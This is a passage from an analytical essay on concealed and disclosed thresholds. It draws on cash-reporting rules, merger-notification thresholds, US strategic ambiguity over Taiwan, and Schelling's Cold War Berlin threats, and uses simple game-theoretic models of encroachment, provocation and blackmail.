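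A provocateur could exploit the same weakness by paying $9,500 in cash into a rival's account several times and leaving the rival to explain it. If banks report at the slightest suspicion, a report is easy to trigger, but one report among millions is also less likely to lead to an investigation. Over-reporting therefore gives an innocent target some protection, but it also protects launderers.

In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators moved away from treating transactions at or near $10,000 as enough to require a suspicious activity report. They stated in joint answers that a bank must also have some reason to suspect evasion. John Hurley, a Treasury under secretary, called the time and money spent on structuring reports about legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*. The change should spare some shopkeepers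 from being reported. Structurers can also learn from it that the amounts alone need not lead to a report, although banks may still run monitoring software that looks for such amounts.

### Proposals to move the line

Near the south-western border, the government has set a much lower threshold. Since September 2025, some money services businesses there, such as cheque cashers and money transmitters, have had to report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000. The previous threshold was even lower, at $200, according to PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware*. Blankenship (2026) reports in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* that a September 2026 order applies the $1,000 threshold to certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico.

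Under the ordinary rule, someone can move $50,000 in five unreported transactions. If reports are due from $1,000, it takes 51. That is a real nuisance for a launderer, who may instead drive to a business the order doesn't cover. The lower threshold also triggers reports on many people who are sending home a month's wages.

In July 2026, legislators from both parties urged FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, to raise the $10,000 threshold. Gacki replied that senior Treasury officials were discussing an increase, though it was not part of the rule FinCEN had proposed, according to Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*. That rule would reform banks' anti-money-laundering programmes more broadly. It was still a proposal in late October, when Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, described a debate over whether it would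 make supervision smarter or weaker.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in September, saying that officials were working on higher thresholds that would depend on how long a bank had known the customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). Considering the length of the relationship adds evidence and does more than exchange one error for another, since a grocer with twenty years of steady deposits is less suspicious than a new customer with the same cash. But a launderer can wait, or buy an old business with a good banking history.

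Regulators have also dropped a plan to tighten a separate rule. On 9 November 2026, they abandoned proposals to lower the threshold from $3,000 to $250 for keeping and passing on information about some cross-border transfers, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*.

### Mergers after the threshold rose in 2001

Before 1976, rival American companies sometimes merged quietly, hoping that their operations would be too entangled to separate by the time the government noticed. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* recounts that people called these "midnight mergers". Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires companies to notify the antitrust agencies of larger mergers and wait before completing them. Smaller mergers are exempt from notification but not from antitrust law, so the agencies can still challenge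 one if they find out about it.

The exemption originally covered deals worth less than $10 million to $15 million, depending on the target's assets. In February 2001, Congress raised the threshold to $50 million. In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann studied how companies responded by comparing newly exempt deals with larger deals that still required notification. Within each group, he also compared horizontal mergers, which join companies in the same industry, with other mergers. A boom or recession should affect all kinds of deals, but merging competitors have the most to gain from avoiding antitrust review. A rise confined to horizontal mergers in the newly exempt group would therefore suggest that the exemption caused it.

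The yearly averages come from Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018).

| Yearly average | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications, newly exempt deals | 1,732 | 5 |
| Notifications, larger deals | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations, newly exempt deals | 160 | 12 |
| Investigations, larger deals | 286 | 250 |
| All mergers in the newly exempt group | 2,128 | 1,595 |
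| All mergers in the larger group | 1,536 | 1,271 |

The total number of newly exempt mergers fell because the merger boom of the late 1990s had ended, but that group still included about 324 more horizontal mergers a year than the comparisons would predict. The estimate drops to 235 without deals above $150 million, or to 241 without the software industry, but remains large. Wollmann attributes practically all of the increase to companies responding to reduced scrutiny. The old notification rule had been deterring mergers that never appeared in the agencies' files, because the companies expected trouble and did not attempt them.

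Unlike people who structure cash deposits, most of these companies did not need to shrink anything. Their deals were already small enough to fall below the new line, so they no longer had to report them. The law forbids companies to manipulate a deal's value to avoid notification, much as it forbids splitting cash deposits to avoid a report.

Some merging companies seem to manipulate their deal values anyway. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40 per cent more deals than expected just below the threshold. These deals tended to have contract terms that left more room to negotiate a low official value. Wollmann had not used such clustering in his own study because $50 million is a popular price regardless of the threshold. There were 293 deals worth exactly that, but only 7 in the $100,000 band just below it and 9 in a similar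 band just above. Since 2005 the threshold has risen with national income, to about $134 million now. It is usually not a round number, which makes manipulation easier to detect.

Wollmann's original study had to leave out about 60 per cent of mergers because the companies had not published a price. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann found that these deals were not trivial. Among 73,685 such mergers, horizontal and other deals moved together until 2001, after which horizontal deals increased relative to the others. Mergers without a published price also became nearly 50 per cent more common relative to the rest by 2011. Companies apparently withheld prices to avoid alerting the agencies.

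He could estimate some of the missing prices because American public companies must report their total annual spending on acquisitions. If a company spent $60 million on two acquisitions and disclosed a price of $25 million for one, the other must have cost $35 million. Most of the missing prices were between about $10 million and $100 million, so most of these deals would have required notification under the original law.

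The merger counts cannot show how much harm the extra deals did. *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, a post on the competition law blog *Truth on the Market*, makes this criticism. Two companies with the same industry code may sell in different cities or make different products, and some mergers between real competitors lower costs. The investigation figures are also partly estimates, since Wollmann had to assume that the Federal Trade Commission opened as many inquiries into unreported deals as the Justice Department did.

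Later evidence is more worrying. In *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025) studied unreported purchases of public companies, whose prices are hard to manipulate. They found that research spending was lower and competition weaker after these deals than after other mergers. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* links the 2001 change to a shift towards companies that make repeated acquisitions. Repeated small purchases are a commercial form of salami tactics, because a company can buy a dozen local rivals from different owners without any one deal reaching the threshold.

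Wollmann found that exempt mergers between dialysis clinics almost completely escaped enforcement and lowered the quality of care, while the agencies policed reported mergers effectively. According to Microeconomic Insights, requiring notice of every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have produced benefits of roughly $2 billion at a cost of $10 million.

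## Taiwan and the undisclosed line

The United States does not tell China's leaders what would make it fight over Taiwan, the self-governing island they claim. This policy, called strategic ambiguity, is the best-known example of a concealed threshold in world politics. It differs from the notification threshold for mergers, which companies can look up to the dollar. RAND's *'Strategic Ambiguity' May Have U.S. and Taiwan Trapped in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes the theory behind the policy, which is that it is best to keep all parties guessing whether, and to what extent, American forces would intervene in a war across the Taiwan Strait.

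### What American law promises

When the United States recognised the government in Beijing in 1979, it gave notice that it would end its defence treaty with Taiwan. Congress set out what remained of the commitment in the *Taiwan Relations Act* (1979). The act requires the United States to supply Taiwan with the defensive arms it needs and to maintain its own capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. It describes any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means, "including by boycotts or embargoes", as of "grave concern". If a danger arises, the president must inform Congress promptly, and the two then decide on "appropriate action".

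The threshold for concern is therefore very low, but there is no set threshold for using force. Washington must be able to fight for Taiwan but is not required to do so. By contrast, the treaty with the Philippines obliges Washington to act once an armed attack occurs, although it is vague about what counts as one.

The United States may not even have a settled threshold to conceal. In 1995 Chinese officials asked Joseph Nye, then a senior Pentagon official, what the United States would do in a crisis over Taiwan, and he replied that nobody knew, because it would depend on the circumstances. Even reading every document in Washington might not reveal the threshold. It can also change whenever a new president takes office, so American officials cannot be sure where it will be in a future crisis.

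### What presidents have said

Some presidents have come close to removing the doubt about whether the United States would defend Taiwan. George W. Bush said in 2001 that the country would do whatever it took to help Taiwan defend itself. Joe Biden said four times in 2021 and 2022 that American forces would defend the island. The last time, he confirmed it when a *60 Minutes* interviewer asked him to, as Responsible Statecraft recounts. After each remark, his officials said that policy had not changed.

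Donald Trump has returned to the traditional ambiguity about whether the United States would defend Taiwan. After meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, he said that Xi had asked him directly and he had replied, "I don't talk about it", according to 2paragraphs' *Trump Says He Dodged Xi's China-Taiwan Question* (2026). But Trump also said that he was holding arms sales to Taiwan "in abeyance" and called them "a very good negotiating chip", as Fortune's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026) reports. Arab News' *Taiwan needs US weapons for self-defense as threat from China grows* (2026) puts the value of the stalled package at $14 billion. According to Phoenix's *Do Trump's Remarks Mean a Major Shift in Taiwan Policy?* (2026), he also said he did not want the United States to travel 9,500 miles to fight a war over the island.

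American diplomats then tried to steady the policy. In June, one confirmed that the administration still stood by the Six Assurances, a set of promises to Taiwan from 1982, but gave no date for the arms sale, according to *Trump backs 'Six Assurances' to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline* (Sim, 2026). One assurance is that Washington has not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales to Taiwan, but Trump had just said that he discussed the sale with Xi "in great detail".

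At a White House summit in September, Xi publicly urged Trump to "oppose" Taiwanese independence, a stronger word than the usual American formula of not supporting it. A former US official quoted in *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call* (Gan and Jiang, 2026) said that Beijing would use any such change to undermine Taiwan's confidence in American support. The American fact sheet on the visit did not mention Taiwan, although the Chinese account did (Focus Taiwan, *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks*, 2026). The US ambassador in Beijing said that policy had not changed (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks*, 2026).

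The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's account, Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Taiwan's minister for mainland affairs replied that preliminary checks showed the reports were not factual and that Washington should explain what Trump had said. *Trump Clearly States He Does Not Support "Taiwan Independence"* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) includes both versions. The wording attributed to Trump is old, and it leaves open what the United States would do if China attacked.

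In July, before the last two of these meetings, the legal scholar Jacques deLisle warned in *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) that the May summit and a series of visits by Taiwanese politicians were contributing to "an unstrategic ambiguity" in American commitments. A government that conceals its threshold on purpose says the same vague thing every time, because the other side will study any variation for clues.

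### The median line and the air defence zone

For decades, Chinese and Taiwanese military aircraft mostly kept to their own sides of an informal line down the middle of the Taiwan Strait. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in September 2020 that no such line existed. Crossings became routine after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022.

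Taiwan also has an air defence identification zone, where it asks approaching aircraft to identify themselves. The zone reaches far beyond Taiwan's airspace, so foreign military aircraft may legally fly in much of it. These are approximate yearly totals of Chinese military flights into the parts of the zone that Taiwan's defence ministry monitors, taken from the ministry's daily reports.

| Year | Chinese military flights into the zone |
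|---|---|
| 2020 | 380 |
| 2021 | 970 |
| 2022 | 1,700 |
| 2023 | 1,700 |
| 2024 | 3,100 |
| 2025 | 3,700 |

No single flight was worth a war, and the United States did not respond to any of them with force. Taiwan sent up fighters against every intruder until 2021, when it began tracking many of them from the ground instead because of the cost. By repeating a small provocation, China had raised Taiwan's threshold for sending up fighters. China also made a more lasting gain. The median line used to give Taiwan a buffer and some warning time, but Chinese aircraft now cross it so often that a crossing no longer serves as a warning.

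Zhang (2026) reports in *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low* that the flights then fell to a three-year low in the first half of 2026. Air missions halved, while Chinese coastguard patrols near the island increased. A defender who counted only aircraft would have concluded that China was easing off. A running total has to include the ships too, but it is hard to say how many coastguard patrols equal one bomber flight.

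Activity increased in the autumn. Wu (2026), in *New Single-Day High This Year*, reports that Taiwan detected 49 aircraft in the 24 hours to the morning of 3 November, the most in a day so far that year, and that 31 of them entered its central, south-western or eastern airspace. Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*, counts four joint combat readiness patrols that month. Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, concludes that several operations had probably overlapped and that there was no single coordinated exercise. A defender who responded to the total alone could have mistaken these operations for coordinated preparation.

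### The case for ambiguity

US ambiguity is meant to restrain both Beijing and Taipei. Beijing might hold back from attacking because the United States could intervene, and Taipei might hold back from declaring independence because it could have to fight alone. The American Conservative describes the policy this way and notes that the latest US National Security Strategy seems to reaffirm it. James Steinberg, a former deputy secretary of state, argues that the policy "has promoted prudence on both sides of the Taiwan Strait" (quoted in Taipei Times, 2024).

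Ambiguity also keeps Beijing from knowing how far it can go before the United States would fight. If the United States promised to fight if China invaded Taiwan, Chinese planners would look closely at actions short of an invasion, such as inspecting cargo ships, cutting undersea cables or seizing one of the small islands that Taiwan holds near the Chinese coast. Washington could promise to fight over these too, but if China then seized an uninhabited islet, the president would have to go to war over it or admit that some of the threats were bluffs.

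Chang Liao and Fang (2022) think the usual debate about deterring an invasion leaves out China's evolving strategy, in which military unification is an option held in reserve. They argue that a shift to clarity would be counterproductive and could lead to rapid escalation. According to the Lowy Institute, Beijing would quite probably take the announcement of an unconditional American guarantee as a step towards recognising Taiwan as a country, and might launch the attack that the guarantee was supposed to prevent.

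In late 2025, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that Japan would consider a military response to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and China's foreign minister said that she had crossed a red line. China did not attack anyone, so this small test is much better evidence that clarity angers Beijing than that it starts wars.

### The case for clarity

Richard Haass and David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations made the best-known argument against ambiguity in *American Support for Taiwan Must Be Unambiguous* (2020). They wanted Washington to say explicitly that it would respond to any Chinese use of force against Taiwan, while still recognising only Beijing and not supporting Taiwanese independence. They thought ambiguity was unlikely to deter a China that had become much stronger and more assertive. A doubtful commitment encourages Beijing to probe, and each unanswered probe gives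 it a reason to try a larger one.

Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* argues that in the early 1980s it mattered little whether Beijing was sure of the American reaction, because China could not have taken the island. Ambiguity also left room for cooperation with China against the Soviet Union. China now has the world's largest navy, and doubt about American intentions "may persuade Chinese leaders that they have a window of opportunity". Beijing can also see that the American public may be unready to fight for Taiwan, having never heard why it matters.

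The Brookings brief concedes that successful deterrence would probably drive China further towards economic coercion, political interference and other pressure short of war, but argues that these methods are unlikely to win Taiwan. This is the main point of disagreement. People who mainly fear an invasion will want the promise to be plain, while those more concerned about slow encroachment will worry about what it leaves out.

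The two camps are also partly arguing about different unknowns. Haass and Sacks want to remove doubt about whether the United States would fight, while the argument about walking up to a line concerns where that line is. A president could promise to respond to force and still not say how much coercion counts.

### A hidden line on the running total

In a simple example, an encroacher knows that a line exists but not where it is. The whole prize is worth 1, and the encroacher takes it in tiny slices. The defender responds when the total taken reaches the line, which is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The encroacher then incurs a one-time penalty *L* and its advance ends, but it keeps what it has already taken.

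Suppose it has reached a total of *x* without a response. The line must then lie somewhere between *x* and 1, so another small slice of size *d* has a chance of *d*/(1 − *x*) of crossing it. The slice is worth taking as long as

*d* > *L* × *d*/(1 − *x*),

which means as long as *x* is below 1 − *L*. The encroacher plans to stop there, at *s* = 1 − *L*. The chance that it hits the line first is *s*, and the amount it takes on average is *s* − *s*²/2.

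With a penalty of 0.6, the encroacher stops at 0.4, takes 0.32 on average and triggers a response 40 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 0.2, it goes on to 0.8, takes 0.48 on average and triggers a response 80 per cent of the time. If the defender had disclosed the line, the encroacher would have stopped just short of it every time, taking 0.5 on average without triggering a response.

Hiding the line therefore reduces encroachment but risks accidental conflict, which can be a very bad trade for the defender. With the penalty at 0.6, hiding the line saves the defender 0.18 of the prize but creates a 40 per cent chance of having to respond. The defender gains only if its loss from responding is less than 0.45 of the prize. With the penalty at 0.2, it saves 0.02 of the prize and has an 80 per cent chance of having to respond, so it gains only if that loss is less than 0.025. A war between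 the United States and China would do far more damage than that on any plausible scale.

The example assumes that the response stops the encroacher at the line. If China could seize the whole prize in one move and keep it, it would suffer the penalty once and end up with 1 − *L*, which is more than it can expect from advancing gradually. Hiding the line does not remove this incentive, so the defender has to make the seizure fail or make the penalty larger than the prize.

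### How much to hide

The defender in the example hides everything about its line, but it could instead reveal roughly where the line is. In the next table, the line's average position is always 0.5, but the range of possible positions varies.

| Where the line may lie | Taken on average if *L* = 0.2 | Chance of response | Taken on average if *L* = 0.6 | Chance of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
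| Disclosed, at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.40 | 0% | 0.40 | 0% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.47 | 67% | 0.20 | 0% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 80% | 0.32 | 40% |

A little vagueness does no harm here. If the range of possible thresholds is no wider than the penalty, the encroacher stops at the bottom of the range, because even the first slice inside is too risky. If the range is wider, the encroacher enters it and may cross the threshold by accident. A defender can therefore be quite vague if the penalty is severe, but should be nearly precise if it is weak.

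The legal scholars John Calfee and Richard Craswell found the same pattern in uncertain laws. Their *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) studies people who cannot tell exactly how much care a court will demand. These people may escape liability even if they are careless, which tempts them to take less care than the law requires. But each extra precaution also makes liability less likely, which is a reason to take more care than it requires. Modest uncertainty tends to produce over-compliance, and great uncertainty can produce under-compliance. In the table, when the range is narrow, an encroacher facing a penalty of 0.2 stops at 0.4, short of the average line. When the line may lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, it aims for 0.6, beyond the average line.

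In law, over-compliance causes harm that the table leaves out. A doctor who is unsure of the standard orders needless tests, and a company may drop a merger that would have lowered its costs. In the Taiwan Strait, the equivalent would be a Chinese rescue ship that stayed in port, or a Taiwanese president who cancelled a harmless trip abroad.

### Doubt about whether there is a line

The results change if the encroacher thinks that there may be no line at all. In the example with a penalty of 0.6, suppose Beijing believes there is only an even chance that the United States would ever respond. As the running total grows without a reaction, Beijing becomes more confident that none is coming. Its best strategy is now to continue until it hits a line or has taken everything. Half the time there is no line and it takes everything, and half the time it hits one, after taking 0.5 on average. Its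 average gain rises from 0.32 to 0.75, and the chance of conflict rises from 40 to 50 per cent. This strategy is best whenever Beijing initially puts the chance that a line exists below 62.5 per cent.

The best argument for clarity is that doubt about whether a line exists encourages an encroacher, although doubt about where it lies can restrain one. Such encouragement may bring about the war that the defender hoped to avoid by being vague. Trump's remarks about distance and bargaining chips therefore matter more than his refusal to answer Xi, which hides where the line is. The remarks suggest that there might not be a line, or that Beijing could bargain for its removal. The retired American diplomat Chas Freeman told Phoenix that strategic ambiguity was turning into strategic hesitation.

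A government may still prefer doubt because a firm commitment is burdensome. The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström modelled a related choice in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008). In the model, a small country can refuse to admit arms inspectors, leaving a stronger country unsure whether the small one has weapons of mass destruction. This doubt gives an unarmed country some of the protection that real weapons would. Because ambiguity can substitute for weapons, fewer countries build them.

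By the same logic, the United States gets some of the benefit of an alliance with Taiwan without signing one. But the other side may act on its doubts. Iraq's leaders left some uncertainty about their weapons, partly to deter Iran, and the United States invaded in 2003 and found no stockpiles. Unlike Baliga and Sjöström's small country, which hides whether it has weapons, Washington hides what it would do. In both cases, ambiguity protects only as long as the other side's doubts discourage an attack more than they encourage one.

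### What the evidence supports

China has not attacked Taiwan since the United States adopted ambiguity. But for most of that time an attack could not have succeeded, so the long peace is weak evidence of whether ambiguity deters a China capable of succeeding. The growth in Chinese flights shows that the policy did not prevent small encroachments. Clarity might not have prevented them either. The flights increased during the years when Biden repeatedly promised to defend Taiwan, although his promises concerned an invasion rather than smaller encroachments.

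Evidence from other countries favours clear promises. In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds examined military disputes between 1816 and 1944 and found that a state was less likely to become a target if it had allies committed to defending it. However, states choose their allies and may avoid promising to defend a country they expect to be attacked. Alliances that deterred attacks on other states also might not deter an attack on Taiwan, which China regards as its own territory.

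Laboratory experiments give mixed evidence on whether uncertainty restrains people. Gregory DeAngelo and Gary Charness (2012), in *Deterrence, Expected Cost, Uncertainty and Voting*, ran a game in which players could speed and risk a fine. Players committed fewer violations when they did not know which of several enforcement regimes applied. David Budescu, Amnon Rapoport and Ramzi Suleiman (1990), in *Resource Dilemmas with Environmental Uncertainty and Asymmetric Players*, asked members of a group to request shares of a common pool. If the requests added up to more than the pool held, nobody got anything. The players knew only the range of possible pool sizes, and they asked for more when that range was wider.

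The pool game is the closer match to a hidden line on a running total, and it suggests that people facing a wide range of possible limits focus on the highest. But several players were competing for the pool, and each may have taken more because they expected the others to do so. The speeding game had a single decision-maker, as in the strait, but the uncertainty was about enforcement rather than where the line was. Students playing for small sums are also a poor guide to how Xi Jinping would act. Beijing cannot learn the rule from thousands of past decisions, as a borrower might learn a bank's, because it may see only one. The safest conclusion is that vagueness about the line can help deter an encroacher who is sure that going far enough will bring a damaging response.

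### Someone else crossing the line

A disclosed line leaves the encroacher exposed to a provocateur. If everyone knows that the line is at 0.5, China will stop just short of it, and a third party that wants a war can trigger a response by staging one more trivial incident in China's name. If the line is hidden and the penalty is 0.6, China stops at 0.4. If there has been no response by then, the line could be anywhere above 0.4. A staged incident worth 0.06 then has only a 10 per cent chance of triggering a response, and the provocateur would have to stage one worth 0.3 for an even chance.

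An undisclosed line is an obstacle to a hidden provocateur, but a smaller one than it is to an encroacher, because the provocateur does not suffer the penalty and can stage one incident after another until one works. Concealing the line deters the provocateur only by making it stage more incidents, which gives investigators more chances to catch it.

Taipei's position is different because China would attack Taiwan first. A Taiwanese government that declared independence in the hope of drawing in the United States would risk its own cities. In surveys the political scientist Emerson Niou has run in Taiwan over many years, most people favour independence if it would not lead to a Chinese attack, and far fewer do if it would. Fear of China is much of what keeps Taiwan from declaring independence. An unconditional American guarantee could weaken that fear, although even a war won with American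 help would do Taiwan terrible damage.

Washington can address this risk without hiding its whole policy. It can promise to resist an unprovoked attack and say separately that it does not support independence, as Haass and Sacks proposed. It would then be hard to decide what counts as unprovoked. China would have reason to call anything Taipei did a provocation, while Taipei would have reason to take steps too small for Washington to call provocations.

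## Berlin and threats that leave part of the outcome to chance

During the Cold War, West Berlin lay more than 150 kilometres inside East Germany. The American, British and French troops there relied on roads, railways and air corridors that crossed Soviet-controlled territory, and they were far too few to hold the city. The city ultimately depended for its protection on a threat of general war, which by the late 1950s meant nuclear war.

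Nobody would believe such a threat in response to a small step. Suppose Soviet soldiers keep an American convoy waiting at a checkpoint for six hours over its paperwork. No president would start a nuclear war over that, and Moscow knows it. The next week the soldiers can make a convoy wait twelve hours, and the week after that they can close the road for repairs. Washington could refuse to say where its line is, as it does over Taiwan, but that would not help if Moscow were sure that no step this small would cross it.

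### The garrison as a tripwire

The Western garrison of about 12,000 troops in Berlin was a tripwire, like the Philippine sailors at Second Thomas Shoal. The Soviet Union had several hundred thousand troops in East Germany, but they could not take the city without killing or capturing thousands of Western soldiers, and an American president would then have found it very hard to do nothing.

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling explains why a government might want to put itself in that position. A promise to defend another country's territory is harder to believe than a promise to defend one's own, so the government has to give up options that it would find tempting in an emergency. The garrison left Moscow with the "last clear chance", a term Schelling borrows from accident law for the final moment at which one driver can still avoid a collision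 and the other can't.

This works against an invasion, but the other side can hold up supplies without fighting the garrison, as at the shoal.

The first crisis began in June 1948, when Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, proposed sending an armed convoy. Washington refused, and the Western allies instead flew in food and coal for almost a year. To stop the airlift, Soviet pilots would have had to shoot down unarmed planes, so Moscow again had the last clear chance to avoid a clash. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time, so this was a fairly easy test of Western resolve.

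In November 1958, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin and threatened to give East Germany control of the access routes to the city. The deadline passed while the two sides were negotiating. In 1959, Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to Berlin, they would burn. "Our rockets will fly automatically," he added, and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling, who recounts the scene, suspects that Khrushchev may not yet have had any missiles to fire at Washington.

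Khrushchev tried again after meeting President John F. Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961. That July, according to The American Prospect (1994), former secretary of state Dean Acheson argued that only American readiness for nuclear war would deter Khrushchev, and that negotiating early would do harm. Kennedy preferred to negotiate. But according to the National Security Archive, he and his officials briefly considered launching a limited nuclear first strike on Soviet military targets if the crisis turned violent.

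In August, East Germany built the Berlin Wall. Kennedy had publicly committed himself to West Berlin and to Western access to it. The wall stood on the eastern side and left that access open, and the Western powers accepted it. Khrushchev dropped his deadline in October, having gained a large fait accompli just outside Kennedy's public commitments.

Soviet forces never attacked the garrison. The tripwire may have deterred them, or Soviet leaders may never have thought the city worth an attack.

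### A risk of war in place of a promise of war

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, proposes a way to make a small step dangerous without promising a war over it. He starts from the weakness of saying that one "may" retaliate. A defender who says this admits that the decision is still open, so the opponent will ask what the defender would prefer when the moment came. Usually the defender would prefer to let the matter drop.

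The threat becomes more believable if the defender does not fully control the outcome. Suppose Moscow blocks the road and Washington sends an armoured column up it. The column can't defeat the Soviet army, but a president might be willing to send it. Soviet commanders must stop it or let it pass. Both sides put their forces on alert, which leaves less time to check a warning and makes a false alarm more dangerous. A local commander may act on his own authority. Neither government wants a general war, but they may fail to prevent one. Moscow can reduce that risk by opening the road.

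Washington therefore never has to threaten something it would refuse to do. It only has to take a bearable first step, which carries the risk with it. A limited war can deter in this way even if the defender expects to lose it. Schelling describes the Western forces in Europe as a series of tripwires, each connected to a chance mechanism, with the odds of an explosion rising as the attacker advances.

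He did not think this required reckless leaders. Even a careful government can't settle in advance how it will react to every event. Its decision may depend on who is in the room, which studies are finished, and how much authority it has delegated.

Unlike a treaty promise, a threat of this kind also stays credible after an opponent ignores it. If Moscow runs a small risk of war and no war follows, it has learned little. Schelling compares this to a person who survives one round of Russian roulette and has no reason to think the game is safe.

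### What small steps now cost

When a threat leaves part of the outcome to chance, even small steps carry risk, and the risk accumulates. If each slice carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of getting through ten slices safely is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 per cent. Ten slices therefore carry about an 18 per cent chance of disaster, and fifty carry about 64 per cent.

Whether 2 per cent is enough depends on what is at stake. If a slice is worth 1 to the encroacher and a war would cost it *X*, Schelling's formula says that the risk deters when it exceeds

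1 / (1 + *X*).

With *X* at 99, any risk above 1 per cent will do.

A larger risk would also deter, but Schelling shows why the defender should keep it small. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the encroacher goes ahead despite the threat, perhaps because the defender has misjudged its motives. To the defender, keeping the slice is worth 1 and war is worth −100. If going ahead were certain to start a war, the threat would be worth 0.9 − (0.1 × 100), or −9.1, so the defender would do better to give up the slice. With a 2 per cent risk of war, the threat is worth 0.9 − (0.1 × 0.02 × 100), or 0.7. The threat is worth making at any risk up to 9 per cent. But if war were worth −1,000 to the defender, the limit would drop to 0.9 per cent, which is too low to deter the encroacher, so the defender would have no threat worth making.

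The total risk also depends on how the risk of each slice changes with its size. If every incident carries a 2 per cent risk whatever its size, cutting the city into twenty slices instead of ten raises the total risk to 33 per cent. Taking the whole city at once would then be safest, so the defender needs something that makes a single grab far more dangerous. In Berlin that was the garrison. But if seizing the whole city carries a 90 per cent risk and taking a tenth of it carries only 0.9 per cent, ten slices carry a total risk of less than 9 per cent, and salami tactics are still much safer than a single grab. An encroacher looking for steps with hardly any risk can use arguments over convoy papers.

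Leaving part of the outcome to chance makes small encroachments riskier, but it also makes small provocations more useful to someone who wants a war. A faked shot at a convoy would achieve nothing if only an invasion of West Berlin could start a war. But if every incident carries a 2 per cent risk of war, a provocateur who stages ten of them has an 18 per cent chance of starting one. Schelling lists "mischief" among the ways an unintended war might begin.

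### How this differs from a random threshold

Suppose Washington rolled a die every month and promised nuclear war over any delayed convoy if the die came up six. If a six came up and a convoy was delayed, the president would still have to start the war deliberately, and almost certainly wouldn't. Randomising the threshold changes when a response is due, but doesn't make the threat to respond any more credible.

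| | What the other side does not know | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed threshold | Where the fixed line is | The defender's earlier choice |
| Randomised threshold | Where the line has fallen this time | A draw, on which the defender must then act |
| Threat that leaves something to chance | What will follow the first response | Events that neither side fully controls |

A threat that leaves part of the outcome to chance does not require a secret threshold. Washington could announce that it would send an armoured column after any blocked convoy, and Moscow would still not know how the encounter would end. Schelling thought that "keeping the enemy guessing" was useful only when the outcome depended partly on chance, because if the Russians only had to guess what the Americans would prefer to do, they might guess correctly.

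Schelling imagined a pure version of such a threat, in which a box contains a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, and if it lands on a certain number, the box starts a total war. Its owner cannot switch it off until the opponent meets a demand. With the box, nobody faces the awkward moment of having to carry out the threat, and a real crisis is a rough substitute for the box.

### The blackmailer's version

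The owner of that box could as easily demand someone else's territory as the return of his own. In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (2004), the economists Michael Schwarz and Konstantin Sonin worked out what such a threat does for an aggressor. In their model, a stronger country demands regular payments from a weaker one, and a war would harm both.

If the stronger country can only start a war or keep the peace, it gets nothing. Once the victim refuses to pay, a war would only add to the blackmailer's losses, and the victim knows this. The result changes if the blackmailer can take a visible action that leads to war with some probability *p*. It will then punish a refusal as long as

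(1 − *p*) × payment ≥ *p* × its own loss from war.

Suppose the payment is 1 a year and the blackmailer would lose 20 a year from the start of a war onwards. It would never choose a certain war. But an action with a 2 per cent risk of war gives it a 98 per cent chance of restoring the payments, worth 0.98 a year on average, against an expected loss of 0.4 a year. The blackmailer gains on average as long as the risk is below about 4.8 per cent. The victim would save very little by withholding payment for a short time and would face the risk again whenever it refused, so it pays. In the model, the blackmailer can extract almost as much as the victim would lose in a war.

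Schwarz and Sonin illustrate this with the Chevalier d'Eon, an eighteenth-century French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. The French government at first dismissed d'Eon's threat to publish them all, because publication would have ruined d'Eon as well as embarrassed the king. D'Eon then printed a pamphlet with small extracts and hints. The government gave in and granted d'Eon an allowance and permission to stay in England.

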